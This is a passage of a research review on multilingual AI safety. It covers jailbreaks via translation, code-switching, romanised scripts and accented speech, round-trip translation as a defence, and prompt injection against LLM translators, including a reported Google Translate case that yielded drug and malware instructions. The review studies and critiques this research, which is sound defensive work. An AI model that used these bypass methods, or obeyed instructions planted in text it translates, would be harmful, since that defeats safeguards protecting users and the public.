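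When a language model is used as the translator, its safety training can make it refuse to translate the texts that the filter needs to check. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) measured this on informal online text. Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 3% of the translation requests in a collection when it had no special guidelines, and up to 8% when its guidelines included an instruction to preserve profanity. *Translate, then Detect* reduced such refusals in every language by fine-tuning the same model on translation examples. In a sample that people checked by hand, the fine-tuned model translated every text that the original had appeared to refuse. Toxicity detection improved in 11 of the 17 languages, mainly high-resource ones, but got worse in some low-resource languages. A developer could also treat a refusal to translate as a warning sign.

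Even a translator that doesn't refuse can cause errors in the safety filter. Dan and colleagues cite work by Costa-jussà and colleagues (2023) on translation systems that added, strengthened or hid toxicity. The filter may then block a harmless message or let a harmful one through. Slurs and taboos often have no direct equivalent in English, and dialect and mixed languages make errors more likely. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) similarly object that translating a harmful request may change or remove the intent that a safety check is meant to detect, and that it takes extra computing. They use these objections to argue for their own method, but don't measure how often intent is lost.

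In the *MAPS* test of agents, translating the tasks back into English closed only about half of the gap between English and the other languages. The other half may reflect meaning lost in the two translations, but this is a rough estimate, and it is unclear which parts of the attacks were translated.

A different approach keeps the safety decision in English but gives the answer in the user's language. Wang and colleagues used a simple version that needs no separate translator, a prompt telling GPT-3.5 to think in English first. Dan and colleagues cite a later defence of this type by Zhang and colleagues (2025). With these methods, the user doesn't receive a machine-translated answer. However, the model must still understand the original request well enough to recognise the harm in it, which is least certain in the languages it knows worst. The benefit of Wang and colleagues' prompt varied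 widely by language.

### Round-trip translation as a defence

The loss of meaning in translation can help a defender. Many jailbreaks depend on careful wording, such as an invented scenario or vague synonyms for sensitive terms, and translation tends to replace unusual wording with something plainer. In *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks*, Yung, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2024) used this effect to defend a model. They translated each English prompt through three other languages in a row and back into English, then gave the model only the final version. In their example, "driving while under the influence" came back as "drunk driving", which a model should recognise more easily as dangerous.

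They first checked how the procedure changed the text, using 50 jailbreak prompts written against each of four models. The prompts became 6–7% shorter and contained almost 20% fewer words outside a list of 3,000 common English words. Both changes fit the idea that translation makes wording more general, though the prompts may also have lost some content.

The main test used the PAIR attack, in which one language model writes and refines jailbreak prompts in ordinary English to use against another. Against Vicuna, PAIR prompts succeeded 98% of the time without a defence, 52% after translation through one language, and 26% after translation through three languages unrelated to English. Three unrelated languages worked as well as five picked at random. SmoothLLM, another defence, which makes random changes to several copies of the prompt, lowered PAIR's success rate from 92% to about 50%.

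Yung and colleagues report an average mitigation rate of 70% across Vicuna, GPT-4, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. They evidently mean the share of successful attacks that the defence stopped, although their formula gives the share that still succeeded. On Vicuna, the attack success rate fell from 98% to 26%, so the defence stopped 73% of the attacks that had worked.

It's less clear why the attacks stopped working. The proposed explanation is that translation exposes the harmful idea, so the model refuses. But the success rate doesn't separate refusals from answers that missed the point because the prompt had become confused. The defence also stopped over 70% of attacks that relied on a string of gibberish at the end of the prompt, and about 40% of attacks that reworded maths problems to make GPT-4 get them wrong. The maths problems contained no hidden harm to expose, so at least part of the benefit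 probably comes from breaking up wording tuned to work exactly as written.

The same process also makes answers to harmless requests less accurate. GPT-4 correctly solved 435 of 500 school maths problems in their original wording, but only 357 after the round trip, a fall from 87% to 71%. The researchers consider this impact promisingly low, since GPT-4 kept over 80% of its performance. But losing more than one in six correct answers would be a serious drawback for a product that translates every message. The researchers tested only maths, and the results could be worse for questions about code, contracts or poems, where exact wording matters more.

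They also wrote the attacks before adding the defence. PAIR refines its prompts using a model's replies, so it should also be tested against a model that already has the defence, but they don't report such a test. They tried only English prompts, so the results don't show whether the method helps with the language gap. *Minionese* (2026) uses the round trip as a test tool instead, repeating it to produce prompts with machine-translated phrasing.

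### When the translator obeys the text

Older translation systems can do little except translate. A general language model receives the instruction to translate and the text as one stream of words, so it may follow an instruction in the text instead of translating it. This is another form of prompt injection. It can disrupt a user's translation, and it could also weaken a safety check. If a filter relies on a language model to translate, a planted instruction might cause that model to give the filter something harmless while the main model receives the original. None of the experiments below tested that arrangement.

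The confusion can happen without an attacker. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) gives examples in which Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small model from Google, replied to a text, elaborated on its topic or continued it instead of translating it. Amplifying a single internal feature that the researchers associate with starting a translation corrected these errors. This is good evidence that, at least in these cases, the model could translate the texts but had failed to start the task.

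Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, studied deliberate attacks on models of different sizes. They found that, under certain conditions, larger models were more likely to obey a planted English instruction. Larger models are better at following instructions as well as at translating, which may explain this result.

*A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024) applied the same researchers' earlier attack to the systems in WMT 2024, an annual translation competition. The systems were given general-knowledge questions to translate, and the attacks added wording meant to make them answer the questions instead. GPT-4o mini labelled each output as a translation, an answer or neither. The table gives the share it labelled as answers, averaged over the language pairs.

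| Type of system | No attack | Direct instruction | Question posed as a new task | New task in a data format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models | 6% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Language models fine-tuned for translation | 6% | 26% | 31% | 10% |
| Other or unknown architectures | 6% | 22% | 30% | 13% |
| Online translation services | 7% | 14% | 32% | 6% |

Fine-tuning a model for translation made it less likely to obey a direct instruction, but the online services resisted best, and Miceli-Barone and Sun conclude that they were the most robust overall. Their lead on this measure depends on the form of the attack, because when the question appeared as a new task, the services answered it 32% of the time, about as often as the fine-tuned models.

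In the same test, systems with other or unknown architectures produced a translation only 18% of the time and an answer 30% of the time. About half of their output was neither, so the damage went beyond the answers. Many of these systems were never built to answer questions, and the judge may have mistaken some broken translations for answers. The questions were harmless, so the rates measure how often an outsider could take control of the output, not how often a system would give dangerous help.

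Two of the language pairs had a source language other than English, so the researchers could compare an attack in that language with the same attack in English. In the more elaborate attacks, the online services were less reliable when the attack was in English, but the general-purpose models mostly weren't. The services' output was often in the wrong language, which may just mean that they left the unexpected English text unchanged. Systems that translated better in general also tended to resist attacks better, but translation quality accounted for only about 14% of the variation between systems.

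Google moved Google Translate to its Gemini models in December 2025. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* reports that users could then make it answer questions by adding an instruction to the text, and that one well-known jailbreaker used this to get instructions for making drugs and malware. If that report is right, people could use the translation page to avoid the refusals they would expect from a chatbot. Android Central's *Google Translate's latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* traces the fault to the service's new Advanced mode and describes the older Classic mode as unaffected.

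The fault appeared inconsistently. *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduced most of the original examples on 7 February 2026, but one question worked only about half the time. A few days later, some readers could not reproduce any of them, while another still could on a desktop computer but not with a mobile setting. Google may have been serving different translators to different devices. These were informal tests of a product that can change at any time, so they show that the fault existed but not how common it was or whether it remains. The post's writer chose not to report it to Google because the company's reward programme for AI bugs excludes prompt injection.

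A translation service can't simply reject every text that contains an instruction, because manuals, recipes and letters are full of them. It needs to know whether the model is about to obey. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, try to predict this from the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word influences the next one. Attention has many parallel components, called heads, and for each head they calculate roughly:

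instruction share = attention to the developer's instruction ÷ (attention to the instruction + attention to the text)

One simple classifier uses these shares to predict whether the text contains a planted instruction, and a second predicts whether the model will follow it. The system rejects the text only if both predictions are yes.

BASIS was tested on four tasks, including translation. With Qwen3-8B as the translating model, its first classifier separated clean texts from attacks perfectly (an AUC of 1.000), as did an earlier method that also reads attention. Three detectors that read only the text scored between 0.915 and 0.995. The results for another task, labelling the sentiment of a text, show the value of the second classifier. Depending on how the developer worded the instruction, Qwen3-8B ignored the planted instruction in 235 to 500 of 500 attacks. Ordinary detectors still rejected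 at least 86% of the texts that the model would have handled correctly. BASIS rejected at most 12.4% of them, and no more than 3.8% of all attacks both got past it and succeeded. BASIS needs access to the model's internals while the model reads the text, so a company running its own translator could use it, but a customer who rents a model over the internet generally could not.

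## Mixing languages and changing scripts

People who speak several languages commonly code-switch. Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, give work, language lessons and everyday bilingual life as examples. Transliteration is common too. According to *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (2024), young Arabic speakers text in Arabizi, an informal chat spelling, because of their keyboards or because they are less practised in the Arabic script. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bangla's roughly 250 million speakers write it online in its own script, in Latin letters, or mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. People who use machine translation also send text with slightly odd phrasing, known as translationese.

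### Why these forms might disturb a model

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A common English word is usually one token, but a romanised word (one from another script, spelled in Latin letters) may break into several pieces that the model has rarely seen together. Dan and colleagues describe this kind of tokenisation as brittle when spelling varies or scripts mix. Romanising a text can also remove information. Romanised Bangla has no standard spelling, and Kabir and colleagues note that it doesn't distinguish long from short vowels and uses "s" for several consonants. They suspect this is why models sometimes answered a different question from the one asked.

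Mixed text may also make it harder for a model to identify the language. *Minionese* proposes this as the reason code-switching works, but this is still a hypothesis. A third possible cause is mismatched generalisation, where a model's pretraining data included plenty of mixed or romanised text but its safety training data included hardly any.

Odd tokens are more likely to produce useless answers, while missing safety training is more likely to produce harmful ones. An experiment has to separate these two kinds of answers before its success rates are a good measure of danger.

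### Four kinds of change on small models

*Minionese* makes the widest comparison. The researchers took 385 harmful requests from AdvBench and paired each with a harmless request of the same structure and length, which GPT-5.4 wrote and people checked. They used Google Translate to translate the pairs and made four versions of each pair in each of 18 languages, for a total of 55,440 prompts. The languages fell into four tiers, from high-resource to low-resource. They tested three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B.

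| Change | How the researchers made it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain translation | Translate the whole request | Rises as resources fall. On Llama, about 8% in the top tier and over 70% in the bottom two |
| Machine-translated phrasing | Translate, go back to English, translate again | Similar pattern, but higher in mid-resource languages (in one, 51% against 14% for plain translation) |
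| Transliteration | Translate, then change the script | 84% to 99% in several languages with non-Latin scripts, near 0% in several with Latin script |
| Code-switching | Translate only the part that differs from the harmless twin | Varies least by tier. In three bottom-tier languages, 42% to 85% on Aya and Llama |

Success rates differed a great deal between models. In the bottom tier, plain translation succeeded about 80% of the time on Llama, 55% on Qwen and 35% on Aya.

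The scoring makes the highest rates hard to believe. An attack counted as a success if WildGuard, a guard model, did not class the answer as a refusal. A separate filter was supposed to remove incoherent answers, but it mainly checked that the answer was in English or the target language, contained valid characters and wasn't very short. Nearly every answer passed, which the researchers take as proof that the failures were genuine. But an answer that repeats the request, translates it or discusses something else would also pass. Yong, Menghini and Bach found many such answers from GPT-4 in low-resource languages. A model with 8 billion parameters is unlikely to have understood such languages better than GPT-4, so some of the rates near 100% probably include many misunderstandings counted as successes. People who spot-checked WildGuard's labels agreed with all of them, but the labels don't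 show whether an answer would help an attacker.

The harmless twins could have helped show whether a model can read this kind of text, since a model that answers them sensibly presumably can. The researchers collected answers to the twins but report no rates for them.

Misunderstanding is a particular worry with transliteration. The example of romanised Chinese has no tone marks, so many different words look identical. Some of the near-zero rates are also odd, because they come from languages that already use the Latin alphabet, where romanising should change little beyond accents. On Qwen, one such language went from 90% under plain translation to 0% under transliteration. A fault in the conversion or the scoring seems at least as likely as a real improvement in safety. The pattern by script may still be right for languages with other alphabets, where it appeared on all three models.

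Code-switching varied less across the tiers, possibly for a simpler reason than confusion over the language. The researchers left the shared, harmless part of each request in English and translated the harmful part. A model that couldn't process the translated words would in effect receive a harmless English sentence with a few unknown words in it, and would be unlikely to refuse.

The plain translations were also made by machine, so the experiment compares text translated once with text translated three times. The extra steps may have blurred the harmful meaning. Yung and colleagues' defence used a similar round-trip translation to weaken attacks, but it ended in English, where models refuse most reliably.

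All three models date from 2024 and are far smaller than the current leading systems. The researchers leave open whether the patterns hold for larger models.

### Up to ten languages in one request

Yoo and colleagues had already studied code-switching systematically in 2024, in a more extreme form. Their method, CSRT, starts from the 315 MultiJail requests. They gave GPT-4o each request in English and nine other languages and asked it to blend the versions into one. The blended requests contained 7.8 languages on average, and about a fifth of their tokens were English. GPT-4o then judged separately whether each answer was harmful, whether it contained a refusal, and whether it was relevant to the request. The table gives the results for the six models in the main comparison.

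| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, one low-resource language | Harmful, mixed | Relevant, English | Relevant, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15.4% | 19.0% | 29.5% | 94.2% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 21.0% | 26.0% | 89.1% | 67.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3% | 8.9% | 3.2% | 95.4% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3% | 28.6% | 33.6% | 97.2% | 78.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.5% | 41.1% | 46.7% | 90.2% | 85.1% |
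| Mistral 7B | 18.1% | 37.2% | 43.2% | 91.1% | 70.2% |

Mixing languages raised the average harmful rate from 14.2% to 30.4%, but a single low-resource language already raised it to 26.0%. Prompts that place sentences in several languages side by side raised it to 28.0%. The paper's headline claim that CSRT achieved 46.7% more attacks than English doesn't fit the table, where the average more than doubles. The number may be Qwen's harmful rate for mixed requests, mistaken for an increase.

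These results are better evidence of harm than a count of answers that weren't refusals, because the judge had to find something unsafe in the answer. The harmful rate rose even as the models misunderstood more of the requests. However, the judge seems to have marked too many answers harmful. GPT-3.5 included a refusal in 98.8% of its English answers, yet the judge marked 15.4% of them harmful. Some answers refuse and then help, but Deng and colleagues found only 0.6% of an earlier GPT-3.5's answers to the same English requests unsafe. The difference between the harmful rates for English and mixed-language requests is probably more reliable than either rate.

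Claude 3 Sonnet was the exception, with a lower harmful rate for mixed requests than for requests in the low-resource language. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained Claude on the underlying requests, most of which come from a collection Anthropic published. If so, the low rate is weak evidence of how Claude would handle new mixed requests.

They also tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B on 160,965 requests generated from different combinations of the ten languages. Using more languages produced more harmful answers, and so did using lower-resource ones. Even two languages produced more harmful answers than one, which matters more for ordinary users because hardly anyone writes in eight languages at once. In each of the three model families they tested at several sizes, the larger models gave fewer harmful answers and understood more of the requests. This is a good reason not to assume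 that results from 8-billion-parameter models apply to much bigger ones.

When a language model replaced the human translators, the mixed requests became easier to understand, but the average harmful rate fell from 30.4% to 26.2%. Yoo and colleagues think this is because the human translators used slang and indirect wording, while the model wrote plainly enough for the target models to detect the harm. Machine phrasing therefore made attacks somewhat weaker in this test but stronger in *Minionese*. It may have no consistent effect beyond changing how clear each request is.

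*Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025) reports tests of three small open models on requests with local cultural content. Mixing languages raised the attack success rate from 36.6% to 68.7% on the safest model. The other two models already refused few requests in English, so their rates had less room to rise and went from about 74% to about 84%.

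### Larger models and romanised text

In an example from *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi*, GPT-4 refused a request in Arabic script but answered the same request in transliteration, an early sign that script alone could affect whether a model refuses.

Kabir and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale, with newer models. Their test set has 1,351 offensive or harmful Bangla prompts, each written in the native script, in romanised form, and mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. The six models tested included Gemma 4 31B, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini. Two language models judged whether each response was appropriate, and a third settled disagreements. An appropriate response refused a harmful request or steered the user somewhere safe, but gave a useful answer if the prompt was merely offensive.

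Mixing languages had little effect. Responses were appropriate 78.3% of the time in the native script and 77.0% in the mixed form. Romanising the prompts lowered the figure to 68.0%. Every model's score fell, by amounts ranging from 3.2 points on Gemma to 19.4 on Cohere's Command A+.

Yet the models complied with nearly the same share of harmful requests in both forms, 35.8% in the native script and 34.0% when romanised. This average combines two opposite changes. Compliance fell from about 36% to 20% on Command A+ and TigerLLM, a model specialised in Bangla. Both also became much worse at answering the merely offensive prompts, and Kabir and colleagues conclude that the two models often failed to understand the text. On the other four models, compliance rose from about 36% to 41%, with the largest rise on GPT-4.1 mini, from 44.2% to 53.0%. For instance, GPT-4.1 mini refused to write political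 misinformation when the request was in Bangla script but wrote it when the request was romanised.

The models that could still read romanised Bangla showed a real but modest loss of safety. Its size is uncertain because the two judges agreed only 48.2% of the time on whether a model had complied. They often disagreed over answers that were partial or redirected the user, and sometimes marked a response as compliant while also recording that it gave no help. They agreed more often, 81.9% of the time, on whether a response was appropriate. By a stricter count, 5% to 22% of responses to harmful requests gave material or direct help.

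Software produced both the romanised and the mixed text, and nobody checked it by hand. For the mixed text, it replaced about 40% of the words in each prompt with translations, sometimes ungrammatically. Real users might mix languages in ways that affect a model more or less than this text does. Still, this is the best available evidence on recent models, and it doesn't support the idea that code-switching between two languages easily gets past their safeguards. The evidence doesn't cover the largest current systems, since the OpenAI and Anthropic models tested are from their cheaper lines.

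Another large test seems to show that romanising text makes attacks less successful. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages and required each answer to state in a fixed format whether the model was refusing or complying. The average attack success rate fell from 75.5% in native scripts to 41.6% in romanised text and 48.8% in text that alternated between scripts.

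But the tasks in these attacks were harmless. They used Wikipedia passages wrapped in the kind of instructions that jailbreaks use, so an attack counted as a success if the model followed those instructions, even though it gave no dangerous help. An answer that broke the required format counted as an abstention, so a model that lost track of romanised text and produced a malformed answer would appear safer. When Pattnayak and Chowdhuri dropped the format requirement, measured success rose to nearly 100%, as one would expect if models were carrying out harmless tasks.

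They also link the effect of script to tokenisation, but the correlations are about 0.3, so tokenisation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

### Speech and accents

Many models now accept speech directly, and spoken requests vary in accent and sound quality as well as language. Developers rarely report how this variation affects safety. In *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) looked at 38 speech models and found that only 11 had a documented safety evaluation that stated which languages it covered. Only three of those 11 evaluations covered a language other than English.

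In an earlier experiment, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (*Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, 2025) turned the AdvBench requests into synthesised speech in six languages and played them to five open models. Averaged over all the languages and models, about 6.2% of attacks succeeded by speech and 3.9% by text. In English, speech succeeded slightly less often than text. The researchers report that speech attacks succeeded 3.1 times as often as text attacks, a ratio that comes from one language, where the rates were 12.3% and 3.9%. Distorting the sound had a far greater effect than the choice of language. One kind of artificial reverberation raised the average for speech to 33.6%.

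Savoldi and colleagues at seven European institutions recorded real people speaking harmful statements and requests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and added a short typed question to each recording. About a third of the material concerned stereotypes, and the rest dangers such as crime, weapons and self-harm. Across eight recent models and all types of input, 5.1% of answers were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other languages. Most of the gap came from open models. Proprietary models, from Google and OpenAI, gave unsafe answers no more than 3.1% of the time overall.

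All five languages are high-resource, so a shortage of training text can't easily explain the gap. Speech doesn't explain all of it either, because the 10.0% includes requests where the harmful part was typed and the audio contained only silence or noise. On most of the open models, attaching such a recording to a typed request led to more unsafe or borderline answers than the text alone. Speaking the harmful part generally raised the rate further.

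Savoldi and colleagues also labelled answers "safe by accident" when they were harmless only because the model had misunderstood. OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 was the safest model overall, but 9.9% of its answers were safe by accident. Better speech recognition could turn some of these into proper refusals and others into harmful answers.

The two experiments produced different results on accents. Roh and colleagues found an average success rate of 2.5% with synthetic voices trained on accented English, from countries such as Kenya and Singapore, and 11.4% with voices built for other languages reading English text. Voices built for other languages may mispronounce English in ways that no human speaker does. Savoldi and colleagues used real speakers and found that the difference between native and non-native English was negligible or not statistically significant on five of the eight models. The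 largest effect was on OpenAI's model, which gave more irrelevant but harmless answers to non-native speakers. Only 18 people recorded the English requests, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of accent.

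## Measuring whether language caused the failure

Nearly all of these experiments report one rate of unsafe answers for each language, but the difference between two rates may not be due to language alone. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a typical result. Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but 35 unsafe answers in 375 attempts (9.3%) when the requests were in five other languages. Software translated the requests, and a guard model with only one billion parameters graded the answers, so translation or grading errors could account for some of the 35.

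Other things can affect the rate too. A model that misreads a request may give a harmless answer, which some tests count as safe and others, such as *Minionese*, count as a successful attack. Models also answer the same request differently from one attempt to the next, so the result of a test that takes one answer per request depends partly on chance. And a request that is criminal in one country may be lawful or make no sense in another.

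### Treating the test as an exam

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Examiners use it to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from who answered what correctly. Here the students are language models, the questions are harmful requests, and a correct answer is a safe one.

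The Stanford team gave the MultiJail requests, in all ten languages, to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, mostly from the companies' cheaper lines. They ran each model in up to four sampling settings, which control how randomly it picks its words, making 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, which produced about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 5 (a safe refusal) to 1 (directly usable help), and the team counted 4 and 5 as safe.

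They then modelled the probability of a safe answer as:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The other terms are:

- θ: how safe the model is in English
- δ: how much safer or less safe this model is in this language than in English
- β: how hard the request is to answer safely in English
- γ: how much harder the language makes requests in general
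- τ: how much harder the language makes this particular request, beyond what the other terms predict
- α: how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose, using invented values, that a model has θ = 2.0 and a request has β = 0.5 and α = 2. In English, the model answers safely with probability σ(2 × 1.5) = σ(3), or about 95%. Suppose also that another language has γ = 0.2 and the model is slightly weaker in it, with δ = −0.3.

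| Case | θ + δ | β + γ + τ | P(safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0 | 0.5 | 95% |
| Other language, ordinary request (τ = 0) | 1.7 | 0.7 | 88% |
| Other language, request with a large gap of its own (τ = 1.5) | 1.7 | 2.2 | 27% |
| Other language, ordinary request, a different model with δ = +0.6 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 98% |

If one request in ten has the large gap, the first model's overall unsafe rate is 18% in the other language, compared with 5% in English. Without those requests, the rate in the other language would be 12%. So nearly half of the apparent effect of language comes from a tenth of the requests, which a developer could find and examine one by one. The last row shows how a model can be safer outside English even when the language generally makes requests harder.

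The data alone don't determine all of these terms. Adding the same amount to γ and to every model's δ in a language leaves every prediction unchanged, so only the statistical assumptions distinguish a hard language from one that all the models are bad at. It is similarly hard to separate γ from τ. To limit this ambiguity, Zhang and colleagues picked 40 anchor requests whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages and held τ close to zero for them. They also assumed that most other requests had little or no gap unless there was strong evidence of one.

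They tested their choice of anchors on simulated data. When half of the requests had gaps, all in the same direction, 60% of the anchors had gaps too, which is worse than picking at random. When the gaps resembled those estimated from the real data, the figure was 27%, but this second test is partly circular because the estimates came from the same method.

The full model predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.94 (0.5 is guessing), compared with 0.89 for the best simpler method. When a language was left out of the data entirely, the full model's AUC was 0.875. The request-specific gaps, τ, did not improve that prediction because they can't be estimated in a language with no data. When all of one company's models were left out, a plain table of average rates by request and language did slightly better than the full model.

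Given the same request ten times, a configuration gave a mix of safe and unsafe answers more often in low-resource languages, and least often in English. A test that takes one answer per request is therefore least reliable in low-resource languages.

### Models that fail most in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 had their highest unsafe rate in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. The results are not independent, because the Grok configurations use only four models and the DeepSeek configurations use one. When Zhang and colleagues used a single configuration of each model, 6 of the 16 models had their highest unsafe rate in English, which is about the same proportion. Five of those six were Grok or DeepSeek models.

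Grok shows the reversal most clearly. Across its configurations, 22.0% of the English answers were unsafe, compared with 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Most of the difference came from the versions that answer without reasoning first, which gave unsafe answers 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The rates for the reasoning versions were 10.0% and 6.8%. DeepSeek gave unsafe answers only about 3% of the time overall, so its reversal is based on far fewer unsafe answers. OpenAI's models mostly followed the older pattern and often gave the most unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese.

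Grok might look safer in Bengali than in English only because it understands Bengali less well. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini check Grok's answers in English and the three low-resource languages for signs that Grok hadn't understood the language. It found such signs in 1.8% of all answers and 4.0% of those in Javanese. Removing these answers changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point, and the rate in English stayed 6 to 10 points above the rates in the other languages. But the check counted any refusal, and any answer that engaged with the subject, as understanding, so it would have missed answers where Grok understood the topic but not the request.

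*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same reversal in Grok, with more signs of misunderstanding. It tested models on harmful requests written and translated for seven African languages, with people correcting the translations. GPT-4.1 labeled each answer as harmful, refused or deflected. A deflected answer neither refuses nor really helps. The table gives rounded rates for five of the models tested.

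| Model | English: harmful / refused / deflected | African languages: harmful / refused / deflected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40% / 56% / 4% | 38% / 18% / 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% / 91% / 4% | 9% / 83% / 8% |
| Grok-4 | 23% / 72% / 5% | 9% / 79% / 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% / 76% / 22% | 2% / 54% / 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% / 81% / 5% | 33% / 43% / 24% |

Grok-4's harmful rate fell by 14 points outside English, while its refusals and deflections each rose by about 7. Misunderstanding could explain the added deflections, and so up to about half of the fall, but the added refusals look like real caution. GPT-3.5's harmful rate barely changed, yet it refused less than a third as often, and deflections replaced most of the lost refusals. The harmful rate alone doesn't capture this shift. Deflections don't always come from misunderstanding, however, since Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of the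 English requests, which it surely understood.

Zhang and colleagues can't explain the reversal. MultiJail's requests were written in English, so they might be most effective in English. But the reversal also appeared on XSafety, which draws mostly on a Chinese benchmark and where 22 of 53 configurations failed most in English. The group had changed, with eight fewer from Grok and eight from GPT. So the reversal isn't limited to MultiJail, but which models show it depends partly on the requests.

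### Two opposite findings about translation

Zhang and colleagues compared each request's gap, τ, with automated scores of its translation quality. Requests with better translations tended to have slightly smaller gaps. The rank correlation was about −0.10, so translation quality explains about 1% of the variation in τ (the square of the correlation). Native speakers also rated 945 translations in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and their ratings had almost no correlation with τ (−0.01).

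Marx and Dunaiski reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In their scripted conversations, translation quality correlated with jailbreak success at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on how quality was measured. Better translation went with more successful attacks, whereas in MultiJail it went with slightly safer answers.

Both results can be right, because the two studies measured different things. Marx and Dunaiski measured raw success, which also reflects how well a model knows the language. Zhang and colleagues measured what was left after removing the average effect of the language. If every translation into Javanese were equally poor, the damage would appear in γ or δ, and translation quality would not correlate with τ.

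The high correlations also seem to reflect differences between languages more than differences between individual translations. Correlating the four African languages' average translation scores with their average attack success rates gives 0.87 to 0.94, about as strong as the published correlations. With only four languages, even a correlation of 0.94 falls just short of statistical significance. Afrikaans had both the best translations and the highest attack success rate, but models may know it better than isiXhosa, so the correlation can't separate the effect of translation quality from that of the model's knowledge of the language.

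The effect of a translation error also depends on the type of attack. An error in one message can disrupt the rest of a scripted conversation, while an error in a single-request attack may obscure the words that would have made the model refuse.

Some translations can contain large errors even when the average effect is 1%. The native speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66 (11% in total), even though Deng and colleagues had also used native speakers to translate MultiJail. By comparison, reviewers replaced 28 of the 720 translated prompts they checked (4%) for *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages.

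Some of the bad translations had very large gaps. A request about stealing a car became a question about warming one up in Bengali, yet the judge marked 57% of the answers unsafe. That many answers to the Bengali question are unlikely to be dangerous, so the judge may have been grading them against the original request.

That car request also affects one of the paper's broader claims, that the largest gaps cluster in physical crimes such as theft and offences involving weapons. The request accounts for 7 of the 15 largest gaps, one in each of seven languages. Among the 100 largest gaps, those tagged as theft average 4.02. Without these seven, they would average about 2.1, no higher than the average for discrimination. Weapons would still rank fairly high, at 2.7.

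MultiJail also includes requests that may be harmless, a problem that better translation wouldn't fix. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English requests as harmless or open to a harmless reading, including one from someone trying to protect a credit card from criminals. The benchmark counts refusing such a request as safe, just as it does refusing to help with a crime.

### Translating the words or the setting

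Even an accurately translated request can be a poor fit for the target language or culture. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers review 30 requests with perfect translation scores and very large gaps. The speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American agency, and in 5 of those 12 the request also seemed less threatening, less specific or different in tone. But they did not review requests with small gaps, so it is unclear whether 12 in 30 is unusual.

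*Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces CompositeHarm, a benchmark for comparing how translation affects different kinds of harmful prompts. It combines 140 deliberately deceptive prompts from one English collection with 140 about everyday harms from another. A translation model translated the prompts into five Indian languages, and students fluent in each language corrected the translations. Llama 3.3 70B judged the answers of three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

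| Language | Refused | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

Harmful answers were more than four times as common in Gujarati and Kannada as in English. The table only weakly supports Shukla and colleagues' conclusion that safety falls as languages get further from English. Gujarati is related to Hindi and, more distantly, to English, while Kannada belongs to an unrelated family. Yet Gujarati and Kannada have nearly the same rates of harmful answers, and Hindi's rate is close to English's.

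Answers that were neither refused nor harmful made up 56% of the English results, the same as in Gujarati, although Shukla and colleagues argue that they were much less common in English. The researchers attribute these answers mainly to evasion, misunderstanding and outside filters, but the everyday prompts seem to be a large part of the cause. Those prompts came from a collection built for models that also take images, and the researchers note that they mostly led to invented or off-topic answers. This leaves little basis for the claim that everyday harms carry over into other languages less than deceptive prompts do.

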